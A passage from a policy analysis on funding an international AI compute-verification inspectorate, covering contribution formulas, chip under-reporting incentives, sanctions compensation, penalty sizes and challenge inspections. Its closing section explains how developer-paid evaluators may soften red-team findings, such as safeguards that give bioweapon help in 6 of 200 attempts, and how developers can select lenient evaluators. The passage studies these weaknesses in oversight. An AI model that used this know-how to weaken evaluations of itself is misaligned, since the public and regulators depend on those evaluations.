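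Suppose a state owes the inspectorate $10,000 a year but needs a record-keeping office that costs $300,000 a year. Without help, it would spend far more on its own paperwork than on its contribution. Full support for five of the twenty members would cost $1.5 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of the inspectorate's $100 million budget. This would help the poorer members and give the others better information, since chips would be easier to hide in a country without working records.

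The incremental cost would be fairly easy to define for a state that had no reason to count AI chips before it joined, but harder for one that already monitored data centres for energy or security reasons, because only the additional work should qualify. A state with no large data centre would need very little, perhaps two people to watch imports or a share in a regional office. The fund should not pay for data centres, even if a government argued it needed one to train inspectors.

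### What would count as a benefit

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, bases each member's contribution on the tonnage of its merchant fleet. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses each member's share of international trade. Curl recommends both as models for an AI organisation, because members that gain more pay more and can see what they are paying for.

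Dividing costs by tonnage gives very different results from dividing them by income. Liberia and the Marshall Islands pay the minimum to the UN but are among the IMO's largest contributors, because foreign shipowners register so many vessels there. They can afford it because the shipowners pay them for registration. Tonnage is also a rough measure of risk, since a country with many ships is responsible for more of the vessels that might collide or leak oil. The formula combines the benefit principle with something close to polluter pays, which may help explain why it seems fair.

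The closest equivalent for AI is probably the number of advanced chips in a country. A state that hosted data centres for foreign companies would pay a large share, as Liberia does, and could recover the money from the operators. But the number of chips measures how much a country gains from AI, while verification is supposed to reduce the danger from it. A country with no chips may have a great deal to fear from a model developed elsewhere.

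A measure of the gain from verification itself would look more like this:

benefit = reduction in the probability of a disaster × the country's loss if it happens

In a hypothetical case, a rich country and a poor country have 50 million people each, and verification lowers the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic by one percentage point. The epidemic would kill 0.1 per cent of people in the rich country and 0.5 per cent in the poor one, where hospitals are weaker. Verification then saves an expected 500 lives in the rich country and 2,500 in the poor one, so under a formula based on lives saved, the poor country would pay five-sixths of the bill.

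Economists often value safety by what people would pay for it, which depends heavily on what they can afford. If this valued a life at $10 million in the rich country and $400,000 in the poor one, the benefits would be $5 billion and $1 billion, and the rich country would owe five-sixths. Counting lives instead would assign five-sixths to the poor country. A formula based on money implicitly includes ability to pay, while one based on lives makes people pay more because their hospitals are worse. Nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to use either formula in a treaty.

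Charging by exposure also raises a moral objection, because countries that did nothing to create the danger would pay for protection from it, and the more vulnerable ones would pay more. This may be acceptable for flood insurance, because no one is responsible for the rain, but it is much harder to defend when identifiable companies are building the models and earning money from them.

States with frontier developers also gain assurance from verification that their rivals are observing the same limit. Without it, they might have to choose between falling behind and breaking the agreement themselves. This benefit is a better reason to charge them more, and it fits a formula based on chips reasonably well. Any formula would still invite manipulation. For a joint research body, Curl suggests charging members by their number of researchers, but says this would require merit-based hiring and a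 cap on contributions. If an AI agency counted only chips above a certain performance, governments would soon argue about where to set the threshold.

### A poor state with no frontier developer

The hardest case for these principles is a country that would owe $10,000 under the UN scale. It has no AI company to charge and few chips to inspect, but an AI accident elsewhere could do it serious harm.

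The case for charging a poor state nothing is that it creates almost none of the risk and needs its money for other things. Collecting a very small contribution may also cost more than it brings in. At the UN's minimum rate, the state would owe $1,000 towards a $100 million budget, which might not cover the staff time spent on invoices and reminders. The political drawback is that larger members may not treat a government that pays nothing as a full member, and that government has no financial reason to care whether the inspectorate spends its money well.

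The state's full share, before the low-income discount and the cap, would be only $80,000, which is one-millionth of its adjusted national income and a tenth of a cent per person. Its citizens may gain as much safety as people elsewhere, and any discount shifts the cost to taxpayers in other countries, some of whom are also poor. However, $80,000 could pay several nurses for a year in a country with an average income of $1,000, while the same amount would be negligible for the United States. Even if payments were proportional to income, the state would still be helping to fund checks on an industry it does not have.

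It is most sensible for the state to pay a token sum. This recognises that the state benefits and gives it the standing of a member, while the people who build and profit from frontier models still pay nearly all the cost. The state might pay $10,000 and receive $300,000 for its monitoring office. Keeping the two payments separate would be less simple than subtracting one from the other, but the state would remain a contributor in its own right, and the agency could refuse an office's expenses without casting doubt on the state's membership.

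Whether countries that pay a token amount should get a full vote is more controversial. In the UN General Assembly every country has one vote, and budget decisions need a two-thirds majority when members vote on them, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news outlet. The 129 members with the smallest assessments make up two-thirds of the Assembly but together pay only 1.7 per cent of the regular budget. They could in principle approve spending that others would have to fund, but the Assembly settles most budget questions by consensus, partly because a budget is of little use if the largest contributors refuse to pay it.

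CERN also gives each member one vote regardless of its contribution, and Curl suggests that an AI organisation could do the same to give developing countries more of a voice. But CERN's members are a small group of mostly prosperous European countries with a shared interest in physics, so equal votes are less likely there to let small contributors outvote large ones. The International Monetary Fund gives larger financial contributors more votes. If an AI inspectorate did this, the countries it most needed to inspect would have the most influence over it.

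The Multilateral Fund offers a compromise. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If the treaty's parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes cast and a majority within each group. An AI agency could adopt a similar rule for its budget, grouping states that host frontier developers separately from the rest, so that neither group could impose a bill on the other. It should not use the rule to decide whether a member has broken the agreement, because the states with frontier developers could then block a finding against one of their own.

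## One inspection budget divided under each rule

The poorest members can make token payments, but a few large economies have to provide nearly all the money, and how much each owes depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a treaty's members are the United States, China, the 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Ethiopia, a least developed country. Suppose also that their inspectorate costs $200 million a year, a figure from the lower half of Curl's range.

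### Seven bills for the same inspectors

The table divides the budget using four keys, which are formulas for sharing a cost. The last four columns are in millions of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Member | UN rate, 2025–2027 | Share of world AI compute | Equal shares | UN scale | Compute | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 72% | 28.6 | 57.7 | 155.5 | 108.0 |
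| China | 20.004% | 10% | 28.6 | 52.5 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| EU members together | 22.219% | 5% | 28.6 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 34.6 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 2% (guess) | 28.6 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Japan | 6.930% | 2% (guess) | 28.6 | 18.2 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| India | 1.106% | 1.6% | 28.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Ethiopia | 0.010% | 0% (assumed) | 28.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 76.260% | 92.6% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

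Equal shares are the simplest rule but the hardest to defend, because Ethiopia would owe over a thousand times as much as under the UN scale. The amounts also depend on whether the EU counts as one member. If each EU country paid separately, 33 payers, including Malta and the United States, would owe $6.1 million each, and the EU countries would pay $164 million in total.

The UN column uses the rates that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Because these members pay only 76.26 per cent of the UN budget, each rate has to be scaled up. China's bill, for example, is 20.004 ÷ 76.260 × $200 million, or $52.5 million. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), like the IAEA, bases its assessments on the UN scale. If the AI treaty also copied the UN's 22 per cent ceiling for any one state, the United States and China would each pay $44 million, and every other member's bill would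 rise by a quarter.

The compute column divides the bill by each member's share of the world's AI computing power. The newest estimate for the two largest holders, dated 27 October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Using customs records, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Most of the chips delivered since 2022 are probably still in use, so these figures are a reasonable stand-in for installed compute.

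The other figures are less reliable. India's 1.6 per cent comes from ABP Live, an Indian news outlet that names no source for it. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, shows the EU below 5 per cent, so the table uses 5 per cent. The 2 per cent each for Britain and Japan is a guess, guided by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that both now play "marginal roles". These guesses greatly affect the bills for Britain and Japan but barely change the overall division. Halving the combined figure for the EU, Britain and Japan would raise the American bill to $163 million, and increasing it by half would lower the bill to $148 million.

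The mixed key raises $100 million by compute and $100 million by the UN scale, and exempts India and Ethiopia from the compute half. The United States therefore pays $108 million, which is 72 ÷ 91 × $100 million plus half of $57.7 million. Exempting India costs the other members only $1.7 million. The treaty would have to define "poorer" carefully, because China calls itself a developing country. If the exemption covered every developing country, China would save $11 million and the United States would pay almost all of that amount instead.

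The UN already adjusts its scale for peacekeeping by charging the five permanent members of the Security Council a premium. According to the United Nations, the premium raised the American rate for 2025 from 22 to 26.16 per cent and the Chinese rate from 20 to 23.79 per cent. This is a useful precedent for charging more to states with special responsibilities. But the premium raises both rates by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same, whereas a compute key changes it greatly.

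The United States would pay $5 million more than China under the UN scale and $134 million more under the compute key. Switching from the UN scale to the compute key would multiply the American bill by 2.7 and cut the Chinese bill by three-fifths. Every other member except India would also save money, so the United States could easily lose a vote on the key if each member had one vote.

### A treaty between the United States and China

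Limiting the example to two members avoids guesses about Britain and Japan and makes it easier to see how much the choice of compute estimate matters. The budget stays at $200 million for comparison, although inspecting two countries might cost less.

| Key | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |
| UN scale | $104.8 million | $95.2 million |
| Mixed | $140.2 million | $59.8 million |
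| Compute by location, deliveries since 2022 | $175.6 million | $24.4 million |
| Compute by location, large clusters in May 2025 | $166.7 million | $33.3 million |
| Compute by ownership, end of 2025 | $186.8 million | $13.2 million |

Dividing the budget by compute instead of income moves about $71 million a year from China's bill to America's. The two governments have opposite preferences because whatever one saves, the other must pay. Of these rules, equal shares charge the United States the least and China the most. They are also the easiest to agree on without exchanging data, which two rivals might value more than precision.

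The last two rows use older or different measures. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Counting by owner rather than location, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent.

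Smuggling is one of the largest unknowns. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for AI compute. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If none of these chips were included in the customs figures, China's share would be closer to 15 per cent than 10, and its bill in the two-country treaty would rise from $24.4 million to $34.5 million.

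ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's compute in two independent ways, by counting chips and by working back from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement supports the estimate, but ChinaTalk is confident in it only to within an order of magnitude. China would need roughly six and a half times as much compute as the customs figures show before it paid as much under the compute key as under the UN scale. That is unlikely, but an order-of-magnitude error would be large enough.

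The negotiators would also have to choose whether to count chips or computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to a Taiwanese news report on the customs data (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Washington would therefore want to count chips, and Beijing would want to count computing power. Computing power is the better measure for a limit on training, since a thousand weak chips can do less than a hundred strong ones.

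Location can also be misleading, because a company can rent chips in another country. Nvidia reports that Chinese customers account for 2.2 per cent of its revenue. An analyst at the research firm DIGITIMES put China's contribution to Nvidia's data-centre business at 15 to 25 per cent when smuggling, Chinese-built data centres abroad and remote rental are included, according to the Taiwanese newspaper article *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (聯合新聞網). A key based on users would capture the rented chips, but the agency would need to know every large data centre's customers, which is harder to inspect than location.

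Even an accurate compute key would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The UN scale is revised every three years. If compute kept tripling each year, the chips counted at one revision would make up only about 4 per cent of the stock at the next. The American share of new compute has already reached 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. Revising the key every year would keep it current, but governments would have to argue about the figures each time.

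Income keys also change, but more slowly. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in the latest revision of the UN scale, China's rate rose by 4.75 percentage points, Japan's fell by about one, and the ceiling held the American rate at 22 per cent. The American and Chinese bills therefore became nearly equal mostly through recent changes, and partly because of the ceiling.

### If the United States stays out

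The United States pays more than any other government under every rule except equal shares. Under the UN scale, the 27 EU countries together pay slightly more than it does. If the United States stayed out of the seven-member treaty and the budget remained at $200 million, the other members would have to cover its share.

| Key | Part of the budget lost | China's bill | EU members' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
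| Equal shares | 14% | $28.6 million → $33.3 million | $28.6 million → $33.3 million |
| UN scale | 29% | $52.5 million → $73.7 million | $58.3 million → $81.9 million |
| Mixed | 54% | $37.2 million → $89.5 million | $34.6 million → $67.3 million |
| Compute | 78% | $21.6 million → $97.1 million | $10.8 million → $48.5 million |

The compute key is the cheapest rule for most members if the United States takes part, but if it stayed out, every other member's bill would be 4.5 times as large. If only China stayed out, the American bill would rise by 12 per cent under the compute key, compared with 36 per cent under the UN scale.

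The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because inspectors would have far fewer data centres to visit without the American ones. If half the budget were fixed and the other half fell in proportion to the compute inspected, the inspectorate would cost $122 million. China would then owe $59 million under the compute key, still 2.7 times its original bill. It would also get much less for the money, because inspectors could not check most of the world's compute. China would probably leave too, under any key.

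A treaty could avoid this at the start by taking effect only after both the United States and China had joined. It would be a bigger problem if one of them left later, or joined and didn't pay. The United States is the UN's largest contributor and also its largest debtor, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). An inspectorate that relied on one government for 78 per cent of its income could not survive arrears like the UN's. If members had to give two years' notice before leaving and pay for that period in advance, the others would at least have time to agree on a new formula for dividing the budget.

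### Reasons to join and reasons to hide chips

A government should join if the assurance it gets is worth more than its bill. The United States would pay $98 million a year more under the compute key than under the UN scale, which is a small sum for a government that could recover it from the companies that own the chips. The political objection would probably be stronger than the financial one. Congress might reasonably ask why the country should pay three-quarters of an agency's costs when it has only one vote of many, and might accept the charge only in exchange for more control over the budget.

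China would pay little under the compute key, but it would have to disclose how much compute it has. It might prefer to keep that secret for military reasons or because some of the chips arrived in breach of American export controls. Japan and the EU would have good reason to favour the compute key, unless they expected to build many more data centres. Only equal shares would give Ethiopia a financial reason to stay out. India would pay least under the mixed key, because of the exemption.

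Only the compute and mixed keys reward a state for under-reporting its chips. Suppose a state reports slightly less compute than it has. Its saving on each percentage point of world compute that it hides is about:

saving = budget × (1 − the state's share of the bill) ÷ the members' total share of world compute

The members hold 92.6 points in total. China pays 10.8 per cent of the bill under the compute key, so it would save about $1.9 million for each point it hid. The United States pays 78 per cent, and hiding chips changes that percentage very little, so it would save only $0.5 million per point. The mixed key would roughly halve both amounts.

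These savings are tiny compared with the value of the chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, so one percentage point is about 440,000 H100-equivalents. China would save roughly $4 a year for each H100-equivalent it hid, and the United States about $1. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and no sensible government would risk exposure for savings of that size.

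A government would be much more likely to hide chips to train a forbidden model than to lower its contribution. The payment key adds little to the temptation to hide them, but it would let a state that wants to keep its chips secret explain away a false declaration as a mere billing dispute. The treaty should therefore treat a false count as a breach in itself, not just charge the state for the missing contribution.

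Inspectors could also check the declarations without entering a data centre. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently, but it would give an agency good reason to ask both governments where the servers went before it calculated the next year's bills.

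## The costs of enforcement and of mistaken accusations

A mismatch in customs records might lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre where a company is training a forbidden model. Members pay for this discovery through the inspectorate's budget, but acting on it costs other people money. If members stop selling chips to the host country, their exporters lose the sales. An innocent developer also suffers if the inspectors have misread the evidence.

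Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, technical staff gather evidence but may not say whether a country has broken the ban, according to a commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Member states make that judgement. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the ban, then allows them to suspend the violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. Countries that impose sanctions bear the cost themselves, and it does not appear in the inspectors' budget.

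### Who pays for sanctions

Punishment is a public good because when would-be violators expect it, every member is safer, including those that took no part in punishing. Suppose one of the twenty states trains a forbidden model and the other nineteen consider cutting off trade with it. The violator's neighbour sells it far more than the others do. Deterring future violations is worth $60 million to each of the nineteen.

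| | Neighbour | Each of the other 18 | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trade | $500 million | $10 million | $680 million |
| Value of deterrence | $60 million | $60 million | $1,140 million |
| Net result without compensation | −$440 million | +$50 million | +$460 million |
| Net result if each of the 18 pays the neighbour $25 million | +$10 million | +$25 million | +$460 million |

The sanctions are worth imposing, but the neighbour is the violator's main trading partner and loses heavily unless the others compensate it. If they don't, it will probably refuse to take part, or agree and then let goods through, and the sanctions may achieve little without it.

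Article 50 of the UN Charter covers countries in the neighbour's position. A state that faces "special economic problems" because it carried out Security Council measures has "the right to consult the Security Council" about a solution, but the article does not entitle it to money.

The largest test came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the Council banned trade with both. Twenty-one countries invoked Article 50 and estimated their own losses at more than $30 billion, according to a 1993 United Nations report. It was hard to separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war. A committee of the Council examined each case, agreed that each country needed help and appealed to donors. In March 1991 the 21 countries complained jointly that the response had fallen short of their needs.

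Donors spent most of their money on countries outside the 21 applicants. A group of governments committed $15.7 billion and paid out about $8.3 billion, mainly to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, of which only Jordan was an applicant. Jordan also received a concession that cost donors nothing. *The Role of Article 50 of the UN Charter* (Carver and Hulsmann, 2000) notes that the sanctions committee in effect let Jordan go on importing Iraqi oil, which reduced its losses by leaving a gap in the sanctions. Eleven of the other applicants borrowed $4.6 billion from the World Bank in its 1992 financial year, but loans have to be repaid, and the UN could not tell how much of the aid to affected countries was new money.

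Relief had been patchy before. When Zambia and Mozambique joined the sanctions against the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, the UN opened special accounts for them. One appeal covered Zambia's capital costs for 1973 in full, but Carver and Hulsmann cite a legal commentary that describes the accounts as always short of funds.

In 1993 several governments proposed a permanent compensation fund, financed by members according to the peacekeeping scale. Others replied that countries deserve no compensation for meeting their obligations, and that the Council might be unable to act if it had to find the money first. The second objection is serious, but without compensation the countries whose cooperation matters most have the strongest reason to evade the sanctions. The Secretary-General concluded that the UN had no mechanism for applying Article 50 effectively.

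The United Nations (2017) reports that affected countries had made no official appeals since 2003, and attributes this to a shift from general trade bans to sanctions on particular people, companies and goods. Narrower sanctions probably do cause smaller losses, but the UN had not been assessing those losses, and governments may have stopped appealing because it had brought them little.

An embargo on AI chips would be a narrow sanction, and its cost would fall on the few countries that export them. The members of an AI treaty could agree in advance to share that cost according to their ordinary scale of contributions. They could limit payments to the first year, since the 1993 report suggests concentrating on losses over six to twelve months, before exporters can find other buyers. If other customers were already waiting for the same chips, exporters might lose almost nothing.

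### How large a penalty has to be

A potential violator weighs what it would gain against the penalty and its chance of getting caught. If it cares only about the average result, the penalty deters it when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a forbidden training run would bring a company $1 billion. With a penalty of $2 billion, inspectors need a better than 50 per cent chance of detecting it. With a penalty of $5 billion, anything above 20 per cent is enough. The larger penalty therefore allows the agency to inspect less. If the run occupies ten segments of the operator's records, and repeating a segment always exposes a false one, the inspectors would have to check these shares of the records:

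| Penalty | Detection needed | Share of records to check | Cost of checking $1 billion of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | 6.7% | $67 million |
| $5 billion | 20% | 2.2% | $22 million |

Raising the penalty by $3 billion saves $45 million in checking, and the penalty costs nothing if it works. But this calculation assumes that every violation detected is punished. If members are unwilling to bear the cost of sanctions and agree on them in only half the cases, the company's expected penalty is halved. The $5 billion penalty then requires a 40 per cent chance of detection. The $2 billion penalty no longer deters, however good the inspection, because even a company certain of getting caught would expect to lose only as much as it gained.

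A large penalty also can't deter a company that is unable to pay it. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, however large the fine, so a $1 billion gain would still be worth the risk. The treaty could require a deposit or insurance before a large training run, or make losing access to chips a penalty. Governments are even harder to deter with money. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may value it at far more than $5 billion, and nobody can make a powerful state pay a fine.

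A violator can also make detection less likely by keeping inspectors out. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation. This would close the loophole, but a developer that refused entry only to protect its secrets would look the same as one that was hiding a forbidden model.

### Fines that keep honest developers away

A company that never intends to cheat may still stay out of an agreement if it fears a mistaken fine. One simple model of a frontier developer's choice treats joining and obeying as separate decisions. The developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat, or stay outside. The numbers are invented:

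- Membership is worth $480 million to the developer, and following the rules costs it $200 million.
- Cheating would bring in an extra $350 million and save the $200 million, but hiding it would cost $100 million. The net advantage of cheating is therefore $450 million.
- The agency fines 50 per cent of cheaters and, by mistake, 6 per cent of honest members.

A fine deters cheating only to the extent that cheaters are more likely to be fined than honest members. That difference is 44 percentage points, so the fine must exceed $450 million ÷ 0.44, or about $1.02 billion, to outweigh the gain from cheating. An honest member gains $280 million from joining, before accounting for the 6% risk of a mistaken fine. The expected loss from mistaken fines outweighs that gain once the fine exceeds $280 million ÷ 0.06, or about $4.67 billion. In this model, the $5 billion penalty that greatly reduced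 inspection would therefore deter honest developers from joining.

More mistaken fines raise the smallest fine that would work and lower the largest. If the agency wrongly fined 12 per cent of honest members, only fines between $1.18 billion and $2.33 billion would work. Better detection is safer than a larger fine, because it discourages cheating without making membership less attractive.

In the model, membership also becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. The $480 million figure assumes 60 per cent coverage. With a fine of $1.46 billion, an honest developer would join only if coverage exceeded 36 per cent, so an agreement that would last once most developers had joined might never get started. The model covers a single decision by one developer and assumes that each increase in coverage adds the same value, so it is useful for showing the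 direction of these effects but not their size.

When most developers are honest, an error rate of 6 per cent can also mean that most of the companies fined are innocent. Suppose 50 companies have joined and two are cheating. The agency would catch one of the two and wrongly fine about three of the 48 others, so three-quarters of the companies it fined would be innocent. If it fined only companies that also failed a second, fully independent test with the same error rates, it would wrongly fine fewer than one honest company in 250. But it would catch only a quarter of the cheaters, and the smallest fine that deters cheating would rise to about $1.83 billion. The second test is probably still worth requiring, provided it really is independent of the first, which it would not be if both relied on the same faulty power readings.

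### Requests made in bad faith

Suspicious rivals would raise many of the false alarms. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The requesting member must give its reasons and avoid unfounded requests. The test ban treaty has a similar rule, but the two treaties differ in how easily a requested inspection can go ahead and in the consequences a member can face for an abusive request.

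| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the inspection go ahead? | Yes, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | Only if the Executive Council approves it |
| When may the requester have to pay? | If the Council finds that it abused its right | If the Council rejects or ends the inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive |
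| What may it have to pay for? | "Any of the financial implications" | The technical staff's preparations |
| What else may it lose? | Not specified | Its right to request inspections or sit on the Council for a time |

Neither treaty makes payment automatic. The chemical weapons council only has to "examine" whether the requester should bear any of the financial implications. These could include the inspected country's losses, but the article doesn't say who would receive the money. The test ban charge is narrower, because it reimburses the organisation but not the country that was about to be inspected.

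These clauses therefore give the inspected party little financial protection. They apply only to accusations made in bad faith, but an honest mistake can cost a data centre just as much. Blocking a chemical weapons inspection is also difficult, because 31 of the council's 41 members would have to vote against it within 12 hours. Other rules do more to limit the damage. Both treaties let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets and require inspectors to be as unintrusive as their task allows. The test ban treaty also bars simultaneous inspections of the same country and lets a majority of its council end an inspection after reviewing a progress report due within 25 days.

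The charge is unlikely to deter a large state from making a justified request. An inspection of a chemical plant costs the OPCW about €158,000 on average, and even several times that sum would matter little to a large state that suspects a secret weapons programme. Losing the right to request inspections is a more serious threat. A small state may also worry that a council dominated by its rivals will call an honest request abusive, or it may be unable to gather enough evidence. Some negotiators of the test ban objected to requests based on national intelligence because countries with satellites and sensors would have an advantage.

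States may fail to request justified inspections for reasons unrelated to cost. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later. The cost of an inspection can hardly have deterred governments that were prepared to pay for missiles.

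An AI treaty should charge a state for requesting an inspection only if the state invented evidence or had no reasonable grounds when it made the request. Suppose a state has good evidence that suggests a 30 per cent chance of a violation. If it had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, it would pay in seven out of ten such cases, while every member would benefit from the other three.

Settling a suspicion before sending inspectors is cheaper still. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the test ban treaty allows 48 hours. But Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that the test ban's clarification procedure has received far less attention than its inspections, which staff have practised in exercises. Governments that join an AI agreement would benefit from rehearsing both, because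 an odd power reading may have a simple explanation, such as a faulty cooling system.

### When inspectors find nothing

If a well-founded request leads to an inspection that finds nothing, nobody is at fault, but the developer may still have lost money. Using the earlier figure, a fully idle $10 billion data centre wastes $5.5 million a day, so disconnecting a tenth of it for five days would waste about $2.75 million. Ten such inspections a year would cost developers $27.5 million, more than a quarter of a $100 million inspection budget.

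All members should pay for that lost time, because all of them gain from knowing that the data centre complied. The inspectorate could hold a reserve for this, financed through ordinary contributions. Developers should still bear routine costs such as escorts and record-keeping, which come with doing risky work. Compensation should also be smaller if a company caused the suspicion through poor records, or it would have little reason to keep good ones. If the request was abusive, the requesting state should repay the reserve, but the developer shouldn't have to wait for compensation while governments argue about motives.

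Private companies would need a clear route to this money, since treaties normally deal with states. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules in *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* cover requests to inspect any facility or location, and an earlier version had a section on reporting inspection-related costs. For AI, the host government could check a developer's claim and pass it to the agency. Because the government might exaggerate the losses of a national champion, an independent accountant should probably make the final decision.

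A leak is much harder to compensate. If an inspector copied the code behind a model worth $2 billion, paying the model's full value would take twenty years of a $100 million annual budget, and would not make the code secret again. The developer might also be unable to prove that the leak came from the inspection rather than from a hacker or an employee. The inspectorate's members should guarantee compensation, up to a fixed limit, for leaks caused by its carelessness, but a government that used its inspector to steal the code should pay for that leak. Spending money on preventing leaks, for example by analysing records inside a secure facility, would probably do more good than promising unlimited compensation.

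A mechanism that monitors chips might also be able to switch them off, so a false alarm could immediately stop a developer's work and cause losses without anyone visiting the site. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would slow the response to a real violation, but it would keep a single government or a faulty sensor from shutting down a competitor.

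### Fines as a source of income

Funding inspections from fines would make violators pay for the system that caught them and save honest members money, but the income would become less reliable as compliance improved. The EU can already fine AI providers under its own law, and a treaty could direct a share of such fines to the inspectorate. If the threat of a $2 billion fine deterred everyone, however, the inspectorate would receive nothing and would still need $100 million a year to keep the threat credible. A single violation after that would bring in enough to cover its budget for twenty years.

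An inspectorate that depended on fines would also have a financial interest in finding violations. If its budget were $20 million short and it kept 1 per cent of each fine, a single $2 billion fine would close the gap. Even scrupulous inspectors might interpret ambiguous evidence less generously, or concentrate on companies that could pay and neglect poorer ones that were just as dangerous. They would also have less reason to help a developer correct a mistake early. Developers would have grounds to doubt every adverse finding, including correct ones.

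Fines could instead go to a separate fund that compensates developers for wrongful inspections and countries for losses from sanctions. In 1993 the UN received a similar suggestion that donors might withhold aid from a country under sanctions and give it to countries the sanctions had hurt. Members would have to provide the first money, since no fines would come in until somebody broke the rules, and they would need to protect the fund from other uses. In 1999, for example, according to Carver and Hulsmann, an American official proposed borrowing from the UN fund for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to relieve suffering inside Iraq, though nothing came of the idea. Neither the inspectors nor the body that decides on violations should control the fund or receive any surplus from it.

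## When an AI developer pays its own evaluator

Evaluators who depend on fees from the company they examine have a reason to find too few violations, just as inspectors who depended on fines would have a reason to find too many. The treaty's inspectors don't exist yet, but evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic pays at least one of them directly.

### How an honest report can become kinder

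Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $10 million a year to judge whether its safeguards would stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. The evaluator tries 200 times to get such help and succeeds six times. It could truthfully call this "a serious weakness" or "a failure rate of only 3 per cent". If it fears that harsh wording will lose it next year's contract, it has a reason to choose the milder phrase, and its staff may do so without noticing. Bansal and Maini (2024) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that financial incentives can bias private companies that test language models, even when they act in good faith.

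A developer can also get kinder reports from evaluators who never adjust their wording, because honest evaluators differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose 40 per cent of them would call these safeguards adequate, 60 per cent would not, and none ever changes its standard. The developer hires one at random, keeps it if the report is favourable, and otherwise picks a replacement at random the next year. Its chance of having a lenient evaluator in year *n* is then

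1 − 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>

This is 40 per cent in the first year, 64 per cent in the second and 92 per cent in the fifth. Nobody has lied, and the developer may believe it replaced the strict evaluators because they were slow or difficult. A developer that knew the evaluators' reputations could choose a lenient one at once. Strict evaluators would lose business either way, so the market would probably become more lenient.

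An evaluator has more to lose if it has other contracts with the developer. If a firm also sells the developer $50 million of consulting each year, an unwelcome report on a $10 million evaluation puts $60 million at risk. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the firm's managers know which contract is worth more and they decide which evaluators to promote.

A narrow scope can make even a strict evaluator's report misleading. If the contract covers only the model the developer is about to release, the evaluator may learn nothing about a more capable model that the company's staff already use. The report may be accurate on every point, but many readers will remember only that an outsider examined the company and found no serious problem.

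### Choice, access and publication

Even a developer that doesn't pay for an evaluation can influence it by choosing the evaluator, limiting what the evaluator sees or controlling what it publishes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it chose METR and keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits.

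Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly defined questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as tier 2 |

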